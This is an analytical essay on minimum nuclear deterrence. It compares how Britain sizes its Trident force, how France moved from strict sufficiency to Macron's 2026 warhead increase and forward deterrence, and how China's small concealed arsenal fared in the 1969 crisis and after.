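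Ainslie's best evidence comes from Quinlan, who strongly supported the British deterrent. Quinlan wrote in 2004 that planners had occasionally tried to work out how much deterrence they needed and build a force to match. Mostly, he said, they had assessed what "the existing or intended force could do" and then considered whether that was enough. Quinlan was describing the early years, but Ainslie believes the habit lasted.

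The standards of 1962 are a poor example. They neatly matched one and two Polaris submarines, but the committee appears to have set them before Britain knew it would get Polaris, so the match may have been luck. The submarines did influence which of the two standards officials relied on afterwards. Once ministers had refused the fifth boat, officials found the lower standard acceptable.

Polaris was about to fail the 1972 standard, so the standard cannot have been chosen to suit it. If the ministry had only wanted to justify its existing force, it could have adopted Bondi's lesser cities as targets and saved the cost of Chevaline. Ainslie's charge is more plausible here if the standard was meant to justify weapons the ministry hoped to buy, since the existing missiles' failure to meet it was a good reason to improve them.

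The navy had already concluded by the time of Duff's study that the Trident C4 was the best successor to Polaris, but Duff's group was fairly open-minded and did not simply justify that choice. It called Option 3 adequate, which undermined the case for Chevaline, as Sir Douglas Wass of the Treasury noticed in June 1978. The officials who controlled the report's timing were not open-minded. They persuaded Callaghan to keep it from Owen and Healey for six months, during which he approved another year's money for Chevaline.

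The ministry's arguments about bunkers are the strongest evidence for Ainslie. In 1978 officials counted the C4's ability to attack the bunkers in Option 1 as a major advantage. Three years later the United States was moving to a more accurate missile, the Trident D5, and Mason wanted Britain to buy that instead. He now said that destroying a bunker would take four C4 warheads but only one D5 warhead. The main argument for the D5, and a good one, was that Britain should use the same missile as the Americans. Richard Mottram, private secretary to the ministry's top civil servant, had already complained that his colleagues were mesmerised by Option 1. He pointed out that Polaris could not hit the bunkers either, and asked whether that meant it did not deter.

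Government scientists calculated that Option 1 would take 27 or 28 C4 missiles, which meant two submarines on patrol and a fleet of five. In June 1980 ministers decided to plan for only four, with the option of a fifth. As in Washington, the official standard helped justify the purchase more than it determined its size.

Britain's current warhead load also cannot be inferred from the standard. In January 1982 ministers planned for each submarine to carry 12 missiles with ten warheads each, or 120 warheads in all. The submarine now on patrol carries about a third as many.

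### How one boat can fail

One failure on a single submarine can disable all its missiles, as the comparison with sixteen separate missiles showed. The most visible danger is an ordinary breakdown. NukewatchUK cites a newspaper report that an electrical fire forced HMS *Victorious* to abandon a patrol in 2022, and in 2026 the boat that was meant to relieve *Vengeance* had to turn back. An enemy might not learn of a fault at sea in time to exploit it, but the crew of a disabled boat cannot retaliate whether the enemy knows or not.

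The obvious remedy is to put a second boat on patrol. William Alberque, an analyst at the Pacific Forum, told Altman and Newdick that Britain needed "more boats. At least one." The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* also doubts that one boat is enough, arguing that this posture was designed for the calmer 1990s and 2000s. But the navy settled for one boat in the 1960s, when it faced the Soviet Union, though it planned to have a second ready to sail at 48 hours' notice.

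A second boat would help if the first broke down, but a new way of detecting submarines could expose both. John Hampford, a Treasury official, made roughly this point in 1979, when the navy wanted a fifth boat as insurance against a breakthrough in submarine hunting. He replied that "the bigger the force, the larger the white elephant". He was right about a breakthrough, but the Duff-Mason report had also called for a spare boat in case of an accident, which his remark does not address.

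All four boats also use the same type of missile. SIPRI notes that Britain has not had a successful test launch in more than a decade, and that an attempt in 2024 failed because of test equipment attached to the missile. The missiles probably do not share a fault, since the US Navy uses identical ones from the same pool and has tested them successfully. Britain and France agreed in 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, possibly including submarine patrols. A French boat would at least carry a different missile.

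Fenwick doubts that deterrence needs a secure second strike. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States knew where the Soviet Union's few intercontinental missiles were and could have destroyed most of them, but President Kennedy did not attack because even one surviving warhead could have destroyed an American city. Similar uncertainty might protect Britain during a gap in its patrols, if Russia could not be sure of destroying every British submarine in port. But Russia would have only a few boats to find, all at known bases. Britain has also said for half a century that it needs one at sea, so a lapse would look worse for Britain than for a country that had never promised to keep one there.

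### American bombs on British aircraft

In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters able to carry nuclear bombs and join NATO's airborne nuclear mission. The RAF had been without a nuclear role since it gave up its own bombs in 1998. The government called the purchase "the biggest strengthening of the UK's nuclear posture in a generation", according to the Arms Control Association.

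The F-35As will do little to offset the weakness of relying on a single submarine. They will carry American B61 bombs, and The Aviationist's *United Kingdom to Buy F-35A Lightning for Tactical Nuclear Strike Role* (2025) explains that both the American president and the prime minister would have to approve their use, whereas the prime minister alone can order the submarine to fire. Britain keeps its own deterrent largely in case the United States will not act, and the bombs would not be available then.

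The fighters are also much easier to destroy than a submarine. All 12 will be based at one airfield, RAF Marham in Norfolk, so a single attack could destroy them all. By Wohlstetter's standard, they would add little to the force that survives a surprise attack.

They do offer a way to respond on a smaller scale. The current B61 has a yield of 0.3 to 50 kilotons, and an aircraft can drop just one without revealing the submarine's position. In the late 1970s Britain prepared to use a few Vulcan bombers for a limited reply to a limited Soviet attack, because the ministry regarded Polaris as a weapon of last resort. In 1981 the army and air force wanted the new Trident submarines to have limited options too, but the head of the navy insisted on one target list and one push of the button.

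But the F-35A can fill that gap only with Washington's consent. Chatham House's *The UK purchase of F35As increases reliance on US systems* (2025) concludes that the aircraft will give NATO's mission some useful redundancy but won't improve British deterrence, and will take money from other systems that Britain urgently needs.

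## France's strict sufficiency and its 2026 revision

France makes its own warheads, missiles and submarines, and it does not need American consent to use them. Under its doctrine of proportional deterrence, or deterrence of the strong by the weak, France must be able to do more harm to an attacker than the attacker would gain by defeating it. French leaders concluded that a medium-sized country could deter a superpower with a much smaller arsenal. Nevertheless, President Macron said in March 2026 that France needed more warheads (Macron 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*).

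### What France is worth to an attacker

Pierre Gallois, an air force general who promoted the French bomb, argued that even on pessimistic assumptions French bombers could destroy ten Russian cities, and that taking France would not be worth that loss. President Charles de Gaulle said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake", according to Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute. In 1964 he acknowledged that France could never match American or Russian megatonnage, but said this did not matter once France could inflict frightful destruction on an aggressor.

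Hyland (1985), in *French Nuclear Forces*, states the doctrine in a form that converts directly into the attacker's inequality:

p × D > V

Here V, the value of conquering France, replaces the attacker's expected gain. French leaders usually talk as if p, the chance of retaliation, were 1.

McNamara's standard did not depend on V, the value of what the Soviet Union stood to gain. He wanted to be able to kill about a quarter of the Soviet population in any case, and his staff needed a list of about 150 cities to reach that figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that France was worth as much to Moscow as three Soviet cities. Certain retaliation against four cities would be enough to deter an attack, but if the chance of retaliation was only a half, France would have to threaten seven.

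V is hard to estimate, and French planners replaced it with something easier to count. *British and French Strategic Nuclear Force Modernization* (Bates, 1989), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports that they originally aimed to kill about as many Soviet citizens as there were people in France. That was roughly 50 million, close to the 55 million McNamara chose by a different method. It was an ambitious goal for a small force of Mirage IV bombers, France's only means of delivering nuclear weapons until 1971. The British estimate for 44 one-megaton weapons fell well short of 50 million deaths, and the French bombs were far smaller.

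A life for a life is not really proportional deterrence, because a Soviet leader deciding whether to attack France would not have counted French deaths as a gain. In 1988 President François Mitterrand instead said that France could destroy an area at least as large as its own territory. This measure has the same problem, since it is based on what France would lose rather than what an attacker would gain.

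The level of damage France wanted to threaten also changed. In the early 1980s officials wanted it to exceed France's own demographic and economic potential. By 1988 Mitterrand was asking for damage "at least equivalent to the stake that we represent". Bates suspects that the government softened the wording to justify delays and cuts in its weapons programmes.

Critics pointed out that the Soviet Union could still have destroyed France after a French strike. A French president facing an invasion would therefore have had to choose between defeat and probable annihilation, which makes p much less than 1. The threat was more believable as an answer to a nuclear attack on French soil, and French officials said that retaliation would then be automatic. The Soviet Union also had to consider how losing its main cities would weaken it against the United States, so France did not have to supply the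 whole threat itself.

### From bombers to fewer than 300 warheads

France's nuclear weapons programme predates its doctrine. In Diploweb's *Quelle est l'histoire de la dissuasion nucléaire française ?* (2026), an interview with three historians, Yannick Pincé points out that Guy Mollet's government ordered the Mirage IV prototype after the 1956 Suez crisis. De Gaulle set out his doctrine three years later. Florian Galleri adds that French policy has since fluctuated with domestic politics and the means available, although many experts describe it as unchanging.

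French governments call their rule for sizing the nuclear force "strict sufficiency". In its June 2026 brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, the defence ministry explains that France keeps its arsenal at the lowest level that can deal with every plausible threat and get through future defences. France does not try to match the size of other countries' arsenals.

After the Cold War, France dismantled its land-based missiles and kept its nuclear-armed submarines and aircraft. Four submarines carry M51 ballistic missiles with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, and France, like Britain, always keeps at least one submarine at sea. Rafale fighters carry the ASMPA-R, a supersonic cruise missile, from air bases and, if the president orders it, from the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*.

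The submarines are meant to survive a surprise attack. The aircraft are easier to destroy, but the president can have them armed visibly, move them between bases, and recall them after take-off. Because the two forces use different missiles, a design fault in one missile would not disable both forces. France regularly fires both types without nuclear warheads, and the ministry reports recent successes with the M51.3, which entered service in autumn 2025.

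*French nuclear weapons 2023* (2023) traces France's official warhead totals. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy announced a cut to fewer than 300 warheads, half the Cold War maximum. In 2015 President François Hollande said France had 300 warheads, three sets of 16 submarine missiles, and 54 air-launched missiles. If each air-launched missile had one warhead, about 246 were left for the 48 submarine missiles, or roughly five each.

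A submarine would then carry about 80 warheads. Their yield is usually estimated at around 100 kilotons each, which gives the submarine about 17 equivalent megatons, twice the load of the British boat on patrol. The warheads' combined yield is about 500 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Macron claimed nearly a thousand times the power of the first nuclear bombs for one submarine, so either the boats carry more than these estimates or he rounded up by a lot.

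One such submarine more than meets Gallois's standard of ten cities. Nobody can infer an official estimate of what France is worth to an attacker from the total of 300 warheads. That total probably depends more on how many submarines and aircraft France wanted to keep armed than on any such estimate.

### From cities to centres of power

At first, France targeted cities because it had few weapons and could not reliably hit much else. In 1977 General Guy Méry, the chief of the armed forces, worried that Soviet civil defence could save many of the people in those cities. Three years later Colonel Guy Lewin of the defence ministry announced what became known as the enlarged anti-cities strategy. France would try to destroy the administrative, economic and social structures on which the Soviet state depended, so that the attack would be hard to accept even if part of the population escaped. Bates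 thinks more warheads and better accuracy made the change possible. Charles Hernu, the defence minister, insisted in 1981 that the strategy was still directed against cities. Ministries and factories are mostly in cities, so the change would have made little difference to the people living there.

In speeches in 2001 and 2006, President Jacques Chirac shifted France's nuclear threats further from cities, towards an enemy's centres of power and its "capacity to act". *France's new nuclear doctrine* (Yost, 2006) explains that Chirac mainly wanted to deter regional powers, including states that sponsored terrorism, and to show that France had options it could more plausibly use. Proportional deterrence helps to explain the shift, because a regional power might have little to gain from attacking a French interest, so modest damage should deter it. Such a power also might not believe that France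 would kill millions of people in reply.

### One warning

France refuses to define the vital interests it would use nuclear weapons to protect. This makes it harder for an adversary to attack just short of the line that would trigger a nuclear response, but the adversary could also cross that line by mistake. French doctrine therefore allows, but does not require, the president to order a single nuclear strike as a warning, which he cannot repeat. According to the Ministère des Armées, the strike would be meant to show the adversary that the nature of the conflict had changed and persuade it to stop, not to win a battle.

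In the inequality, the warning raises the adversary's estimate of p. A government that doubted French resolve would have much less reason to doubt it after a nuclear explosion. France rules out a second warning to prevent a slow exchange of limited strikes, in which the stronger side would have more weapons to use.

Some French officers wanted options short of full retaliation. In 1980 General Pierre Hautefeuille argued for limited strikes because they would help to deter limited Soviet strikes and would make a French president less likely to be deterred by his own threat. General Jeannou Lacaze, who headed the armed forces in the early 1980s, replied that such options would imply that the president might not order full retaliation. Admiral Jacques Bonnemaison, who commanded the missile submarines, said "We give them the entire sausage," meaning that France would strike all at once rather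 than in stages.

Both generals had a point. The warning is effectively a limited option, and if the adversary answers it with a limited strike, the president still has to choose between giving in and retaliating, which would probably lead to France's destruction. But the warning requires very few weapons, so it adds little to the arsenal.

### Macron's speech of 2 March 2026

Macron announced at Île Longue, the submarine base in Brittany, that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads and that France would stop publishing figures for its arsenal. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* describes the increase as the first since 1992.

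Macron's four reasons were better defences, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and the risks of proliferation. He denied that France was joining an arms race and said it did not need to match the size of any other country's arsenal.

Improved missile defences, if they work, are a good reason to add warheads, as Moscow's interceptors were for American planners. But the French defence ministry also maintains that hopes of a technological shield against its missiles are illusory. Both can be true only if France has to keep improving or enlarging its force to stay ahead of those defences.

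Coordination between adversaries is a stronger reason. A force just large enough to deter Russia might have nothing left to deter a second country after a war with Russia. To threaten both at once, France has to add the two requirements together. The rise of regional powers and the spread of nuclear weapons are weaker reasons taken separately, because France already has far more warheads than it would need to deter a small state.

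Macron also described the required damage differently from Mitterrand. He wanted any adversary or combination of adversaries to be certain of suffering damage it would not recover from, and he said no state, however vast, would recover from a French attack. This standard is closer to McNamara's assured destruction than to proportional deterrence, since Russia could lose far more than France is worth to it and still recover. Macron even spoke of preserving France's "assured" power of destruction. Presidents have always used frightening language about nuclear weapons, so his wording may not reflect a change in the war plans, but taken literally it requires more damage than Mitterrand's did.

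The Ministère des Armées insists that France still keeps its forces at the lowest possible level. Outsiders will find that hard to check because the warhead total is secret. The secrecy will also make it harder for an adversary to calculate how many French warheads its defences would have to stop.

### Does protecting allies take more weapons?

Macron also announced forward deterrence (*dissuasion avancée*). Allies can take part in French nuclear exercises and support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and France may temporarily send parts of its strategic air force to their territory. Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark joined Britain in agreeing to talks, and Norway had expressed interest by June. The French president alone will still decide whether to use the weapons. Macron ruled out a guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid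 promise would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty.

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's government tried something similar in 1976, when it spoke of an "enlarged sanctuary" beyond French territory. It dropped the term after critics objected to extending deterrence to other countries.

The case for more French weapons starts with p, the perceived probability of retaliation. If Moscow thought France 90 per cent likely to retaliate for an attack on Paris but only 10 per cent likely to retaliate for one on Warsaw, France would have to threaten nine times as much damage to deter an attack on Warsaw that offered the same gain. Control of several European countries would also be worth more to Moscow than control of France alone. American advocates of larger forces make a similar argument about US alliances.

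But adding warheads is a poor way to compensate for a low p, because nine times as many warheads would not do nine times the damage. Russia might also gain much less from a limited attack on an ally than from conquering France. If one French submarine can already inflict a loss that Russia would never recover from, the remaining doubt is whether the French president would give the order. Macron did not list protecting allies among his reasons for adding warheads.

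This argument is the more convincing about warheads, but protecting allies probably does require more of other capabilities. Macron wanted Europe to have better early warning, air defences and long-range conventional missiles, so that it could resist an attack without France having to choose quickly between nuclear war and doing nothing.

Sending aircraft abroad could affect both the chance of retaliation and the number of surviving weapons. Macron compared the dispersed aircraft to an archipelago that would complicate an enemy's calculations. A Russian attack on an allied base might hit French nuclear forces, which would make a French response more likely. Russia would also have to attack more places to destroy the aircraft. But aircraft on the ground are vulnerable, and bases in Poland are close to Russia. Ellsberg warned that vulnerable weapons in Europe could add more to a first strike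 than to retaliation, giving Moscow a reason to attack early. The danger is smaller here because the French submarines would survive such an attack.

Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) notes that forward deterrence is also intended to prevent proliferation, since allies who trust French protection have less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

### Coordination with Britain

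France and Britain had already agreed in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025 that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries. As the Ministère des Armées summarises it, the declaration does not commit either country to a nuclear response. A joint steering group first met that December.

On 20 and 21 October 2026, France and the United Kingdom held Exercise Rummy. Rafales took off from Saint-Dizier in eastern France and simulated a nuclear strike over the Mediterranean, escorted by British Typhoon fighters, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026). The exercise involved no nuclear weapons. An analyst quoted in Ruitenberg's *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (2026) called it a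 revolution for the French Strategic Air Forces, which had always operated alone.

Escorts help with one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles, getting past enemy fighters and missiles. They would not help the submarines that both countries mainly depend on for retaliation.

The political effect could be larger. If Russia thought that each country had a 10 per cent chance of retaliating for an attack on an ally, and would decide independently, it would see a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one would retaliate. The damage needed to deter Russia would fall from ten times its expected gain to about five times. Close coordination could reduce that benefit if each government would refuse to act without the other, because Russia would then face only one decision. It could also increase the benefit by making each government more confident that it would not have to act alone.

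Russia also has to guess what future French presidents would do, and Macron's term ends in 2027. Fayet (2026) found in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* that Macron's speech preserved a relative consensus among French politicians despite strong criticism beforehand, so the policy may outlast his presidency.

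## China's small hidden force and the 1969 crisis

In 1969 China had no missile that could reach Moscow and no undetectable submarine of the kind Britain and France rely on. It had tested its first nuclear device only five years earlier. Wu, the Chinese scholar who defined assured retaliation, counts two H-6 medium bombers and a small number of DF-2 missiles in its force that year. The missiles could hit a few cities in the Soviet Far East. A bomber could in theory have reached Moscow on a one-way flight, but Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the nuclear programme, thought it clumsy, slow and vulnerable to radar. He had wanted the DF-2 mainly to train troops and because having it might "embolden ourselves".

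That summer the Soviet Union hinted that it might destroy this force, but it did not attack. Its reasons for holding back matter for minimum deterrence because few nuclear states have had so small an arsenal when facing a superpower.

### Zhenbao and the Soviet threats

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed and killed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao Zedong meant the attack to deter the Soviet Union. Moscow had built up its forces along the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Mao wanted to show that China would fight back, but Soviet leaders saw the attack only as aggression. The Soviet side apparently started a larger battle on the island on 15 March, and the two armies clashed elsewhere along the border in the following months.

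Gerson finds little sign that nuclear weapons influenced China's decision to attack. Mao presumably did not expect the Soviet Union to destroy China over a river island, though nobody doubted that it could.

Moscow then combined offers to negotiate with hints that it might bomb China's nuclear sites. Beijing dismissed the hints at first. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to such an attack. Later that month American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which would let it ready all its aircraft at once. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments. The next day an editorial in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, said that a war with China would involve "lethal armament and modern means of delivery".

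Helms's disclosure made the threat believable in Beijing. Gerson suggests that Chinese leaders thought Washington would not have publicised the inquiries unless it took them seriously. When Moscow proposed talks again in September, China agreed. Gerson considers this a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make an opponent do something it has refused to do.

The threats also frightened Chinese leaders more than Moscow probably intended. They began to suspect, on little evidence, that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao and most of the other top leaders had left Beijing. On 17 October Marshal Lin Biao, who ran the armed forces day to day, put them all on alert, including the missile troops. (Gerson dates the nuclear alert to the 18th.) Both Wu and Gerson call it the only time China has put its nuclear forces on alert.

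Those forces may not have been able to do much. The DF-2 used liquid oxygen, so a fuelled missile had to be launched within hours. The missile troops, known as the Second Artillery, were also caught up in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his rivals in the party. In July 1967 the military leadership appointed General Xiang Shouzhi to command them, but political opponents denounced him 43 days later, before he had learned of the appointment.

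### What held Moscow back

Wu believes that Soviet leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons. Among other evidence, he cites a memoir by Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. According to Shevchenko, Marshal Grechko urged the Politburo to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". Gerson puts more weight on diplomacy and treats the Soviet threats as a way to force China to negotiate.

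The inquiries abroad fit either account. A government planning an attack would want to know how Washington would respond, and one that was bluffing could expect the question to leak, as it did within nine days. The grounded aircraft are also ambiguous. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought such a stand-down might signal an attack and was at least "a brutal warning". Soviet leaders may have disagreed, with Grechko pressing for war while others were content to frighten Beijing.

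Sources agree more closely that China's bombs were not the main deterrent. Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, recalled that Moscow did not fear China's nuclear potential in this period. Shevchenko wrote that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told him in 1970 that a large nuclear attack on China would mean world war, while a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Chinese leaders also relied on the prospect of a people's war, drawing an invader into a long struggle against a huge population. When Premier Zhou Enlai met Kosygin at Beijing airport in September 1969, he said that China would resist a preventive war "to the end" but did not mention nuclear retaliation.

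A long war counts as part of the damage, D, in the attacker's inequality. A surprise attack could have destroyed China's two bombers on the ground, but it could not have removed the danger of fighting in China for years afterwards. Gerson concludes that conventional forces can help deter even a nuclear attack.

Wu treats the crisis as a case in which there was too little uncertainty to deter Moscow. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because Moscow did not attack, and nobody can tell whether it would have if China had been weaker on the ground. The recollections show only that Soviet officers gave other reasons for holding back.

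### How doubt deters an attacker

Wu argues more broadly that China later acquired a working deterrent without ever being sure that it could retaliate. The argument is based on first-strike uncertainty, a term introduced by Devin Hagerty, a political scientist who studied the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan. In his view, a state can prevent a pre-emptive attack by planting "a seed of doubt" in enemy leaders' minds about whether they can destroy all its nuclear weapons before it retaliates. Wu expresses this doubt as the probability that a state that strikes first will suffer retaliation. This is the p in the attacker's inequality, assuming the victim is willing to retaliate.

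An attacker has reason to doubt for as long as it might fail to destroy a weapon it has found, or might have overlooked one. Suppose it has found n missiles and has a probability d of destroying each, independently of the others. Suppose it also thinks there is a probability h that at least one usable missile remains hidden. It escapes retaliation only if it destroys everything it has found and nothing else exists, so the chance of retaliation is

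1 − (1 − h) × dⁿ

This assumes that any surviving missile would be launched and would arrive. The table uses invented values of d and h.

| Missiles found | Chance of destroying each | Chance that another is hidden | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99% | 0% | 22% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 39% |
| 25 | 99% | 20% | 38% |
| 25 | 99% | 50% | 61% |
| 25 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

If an attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden missile, rather than none, this deters it about as well as 22 more visible missiles would. The suspicion can still deter an attacker with perfect weapons, against which extra visible missiles would add nothing.

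McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1983 that an attacker needs to destroy very nearly 100 per cent of the enemy's nuclear weapons to be safe. Denis Healey said that 5 per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians. To bring the chance of retaliation by a force of 25 missiles below 5 per cent, an attacker would have to be 99.8 per cent sure of destroying each one and certain that there was no twenty-sixth. Wu applies Healey's remark, which was about whether the Americans would choose to retaliate, to the question of whether China would be able to. If an attacker doubts both the enemy's will and its ability to retaliate, the two probabilities must be multiplied, which weakens the threat.

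Hidden missiles can also become vulnerable all at once, because a spy in the right headquarters could reveal every hiding place. The owner might never find out, and would still believe the attacker was unsure where the missiles were.

Bundy's related idea of existential deterrence was that survivable nuclear forces make leaders cautious regardless of doctrine or exact numbers. He assumed that each side had enough survivable weapons that no leader could imagine disarming the other. The historian Marc Trachtenberg dropped that condition and argued that the mere existence of nuclear forces makes leaders more careful because any conflict might escalate.

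By most accounts, China's nuclear forces in 1969 were not survivable. Shlykov's recollection suggests that Bundy was right to make survivability a condition. The Zhenbao ambush is also hard to reconcile with Trachtenberg's view, since Mao attacked the border guards of a nuclear superpower. It does not contradict Bundy's narrower claim that leaders would find nuclear war itself overwhelmingly unattractive.

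### Hiding missiles instead of building them

Marshal Nie wanted China to have "the rudimentary means of counter strike". Wu thinks Nie chose "rudimentary" because he expected retaliation to be possible but not certain. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, soon to be China's paramount leader, spoke of using modern weapons to fight a guerrilla war. The missile troops spent more than ten years digging tunnels and other underground shelters, and finished in 1995.

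Wu reconstructs the missile crews' routine from Chinese press reports. The missiles stay in underground tunnels in peacetime. If China learns that an enemy is preparing to attack, crews drive them to camouflaged sites and move them to launch points only when ordered. On the road, the crews stop and cover their vehicles when a satellite is about to pass overhead. Alternatively, the missiles stay in the tunnels during the attack, and the crews bring them out afterwards if the entrances are still open.

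The 1991 Gulf War seems to support this approach. American and allied aircraft made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against relying on the comparison, because the United States watches China's missiles far more closely in peacetime than it ever watched Iraq's.

China also makes its force more vulnerable on purpose. Wu wrote in 2013 that China stored most of its warheads away from the missiles to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches. Troops therefore needed warning and time to bring them together, and might have had neither after a surprise attack. He argues that Chinese leaders cared more about political control of the weapons than about how many would survive.

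Keeping locations secret matters much more to such a force than it did to the superpowers. In START I, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the numbers and coordinates of their missiles and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. This reassured both and was fairly safe, because each had submarines and many silos. In the formula, openness reduces h to zero. That hardly matters to a state whose weapons would survive anyway, but it would give an attacker the location of every silo in a state that has only 20. Wu noted in 2013 that China's silos did not show up on Google Earth, although he did not claim that American spy satellites had missed them.

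The secrecy also left outsiders guessing how many warheads China had. Arms Control Wonk's *Counting China's bombs* traces their estimates from "about 100 warheads" in 2004 to a 2011 claim that China might have more than 3,000. Wu rejected the higher figure by estimating how much bomb material China had. Its 1.8 tonnes of plutonium would make 450 warheads at 4 kilograms each, and its 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium would make 640 at 25 kilograms each. He assumed that China kept about half in reserve, which left 200 to 300 warheads.

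Wu thinks such misjudgements can help keep the peace, because each side overestimates the other's ability to retaliate while knowing its own weaknesses. But an opponent who thinks 3,000 warheads are hidden may also prepare for war against a force of that size.

### "How uncertain is enough?"

Wu looks for the moment when each government began to believe that China could retaliate, and treats the force China had then, rather than a percentage, as the threshold.

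| Period | China's main weapons | Foreign governments' view | Chinese leaders' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1970 | A few DF-2 missiles and H-6 bombers | Could not retaliate | Could not retaliate |
| Mid-1970s | About 25 DF-3 missiles | Could retaliate | Could not retaliate |
| Mid-1980s | About 110 DF-3s, eight DF-4s and two DF-5s | Could retaliate | Could retaliate |

The DF-3 was mobile and used fuel that crews could store in the field, but they still needed at least four hours to prepare one for launch. Even so, a 1974 American intelligence estimate credited China with a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union, partly because of concealment and mobility.

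Chinese leaders knew of weaknesses in their missile force that satellites could not photograph. Zhou Enlai worried that the Second Artillery would become an "empty shell". In the mid-1970s very few of its regiments could launch a missile without help from the factories or test ranges, and the force did not carry out an independent launch until 1977. Each year, after the trained soldiers left, it could not operate its missiles for about six months. It solved that problem around 1980 by training recruits in a separate unit, and it went on combat duty in 1984.

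The ten-year gap between foreign and Chinese confidence is Wu's most interesting finding, but it doesn't quite establish how much uncertainty deters. A government could believe that China was able to retaliate without being deterred, and there was no later crisis like that of 1969 to test this. The evidence for the Soviet view is also weak, because Wu had no Soviet intelligence estimates and relied on a Russian colonel who wrote in 1994 that China had acquired a substantial nuclear force in 1974. The American estimate concerned retaliation against the Soviet Union. Since the DF-3 could not reach the United States, the estimate is little evidence of what would have deterred Washington.

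In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in those years and remained so. Glaser and Fetter's estimates for China's silos are consistent with this finding.

The Second Artillery went on combat duty in 1984, which Wu treats as the sign that Chinese leaders had become confident in their force, although in his model it might well have failed that year. He concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's summary of his seminar, says that China also counted on the nuclear taboo, the widespread revulsion against using nuclear weapons.

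China may also have accepted a vulnerable force because it could not build a better one. Its first missile submarine was so noisy that it reportedly never made a deterrent patrol, and political turmoil badly disrupted production for years. One factory made only seven guidance platforms for large rockets between 1971 and 1977, then five in the first half of 1978.

### Rival readings of a small force

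Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control analyst, agrees with Wu that China set a low standard. He argues that its leaders thought deterrence depended very little on the size, arrangement or readiness of their forces, and so that a few weapons could achieve most of what a large arsenal could.

Fravel and Medeiros, two American specialists on China, objected in 2010 that Lewis had inferred these beliefs from the small size of the arsenal, an objection that also applies to part of Wu's 2020 argument. Fravel and Medeiros instead studied the memoirs, chronologies and collected writings of Chinese leaders, and concluded that Mao and Deng believed in assured retaliation, not minimum deterrence. Both leaders thought a small number of survivable weapons would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage. The military lacked the expertise and the political freedom to work out what this required, so for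 decades nobody defined "survivable" or "unacceptable".

In 1958 Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. But he was describing the weapons' power, and he never turned the estimate into a requirement for deterring Moscow or Washington.

Some of the disagreement is over what "assured retaliation" means. China has never met Wu's strict definition. Fravel and Medeiros use the term for a strategy of threatening retaliation with survivable weapons, which China could pursue for decades without having enough of them. They think China was vulnerable because it had not yet achieved its aim, while Lewis takes the vulnerability as evidence that the aim was modest. The two views lead to different predictions about what China will do with more money and better technology, and the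 expansion since 2020 is easier to explain if Fravel and Medeiros are right.

Scholars also disagree about whether the small force worked. Avery Goldstein, an American political scientist, argued that even a weak Chinese force could deter an attack by creating first-strike uncertainty. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China and use that advantage to coerce it. *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Chen, 2006) disputed their claim. Wu takes a position between the extremes. He thinks Goldstein too readily assumed that any doubt is enough to deter, and that Lieber and Press assumed perfect American intelligence.

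Wu's criticism of Lieber and Press is the more important one. A calculation can show that the known missiles would probably not survive, but before attacking, a president also has to believe that there are no others. Even a small chance of being wrong could deter an attack. The 1969 crisis counts against Goldstein's view, because China had some weapons then and Soviet officers apparently ignored them.

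### From 290 warheads to 620

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. SIPRI estimated that it had 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. Choi (2026) reported in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* that about 34 of these were deployed with operational forces, compared with 24 in 2025. The rest were probably in storage. The United States has about 3,700 warheads.

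Since 2020 China has also built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports another 30 new silos at older sites. Choi gives a total of 775 land-based silos, but that figure includes launchers of every kind, 300 of them for the road-mobile, intermediate-range DF-26.

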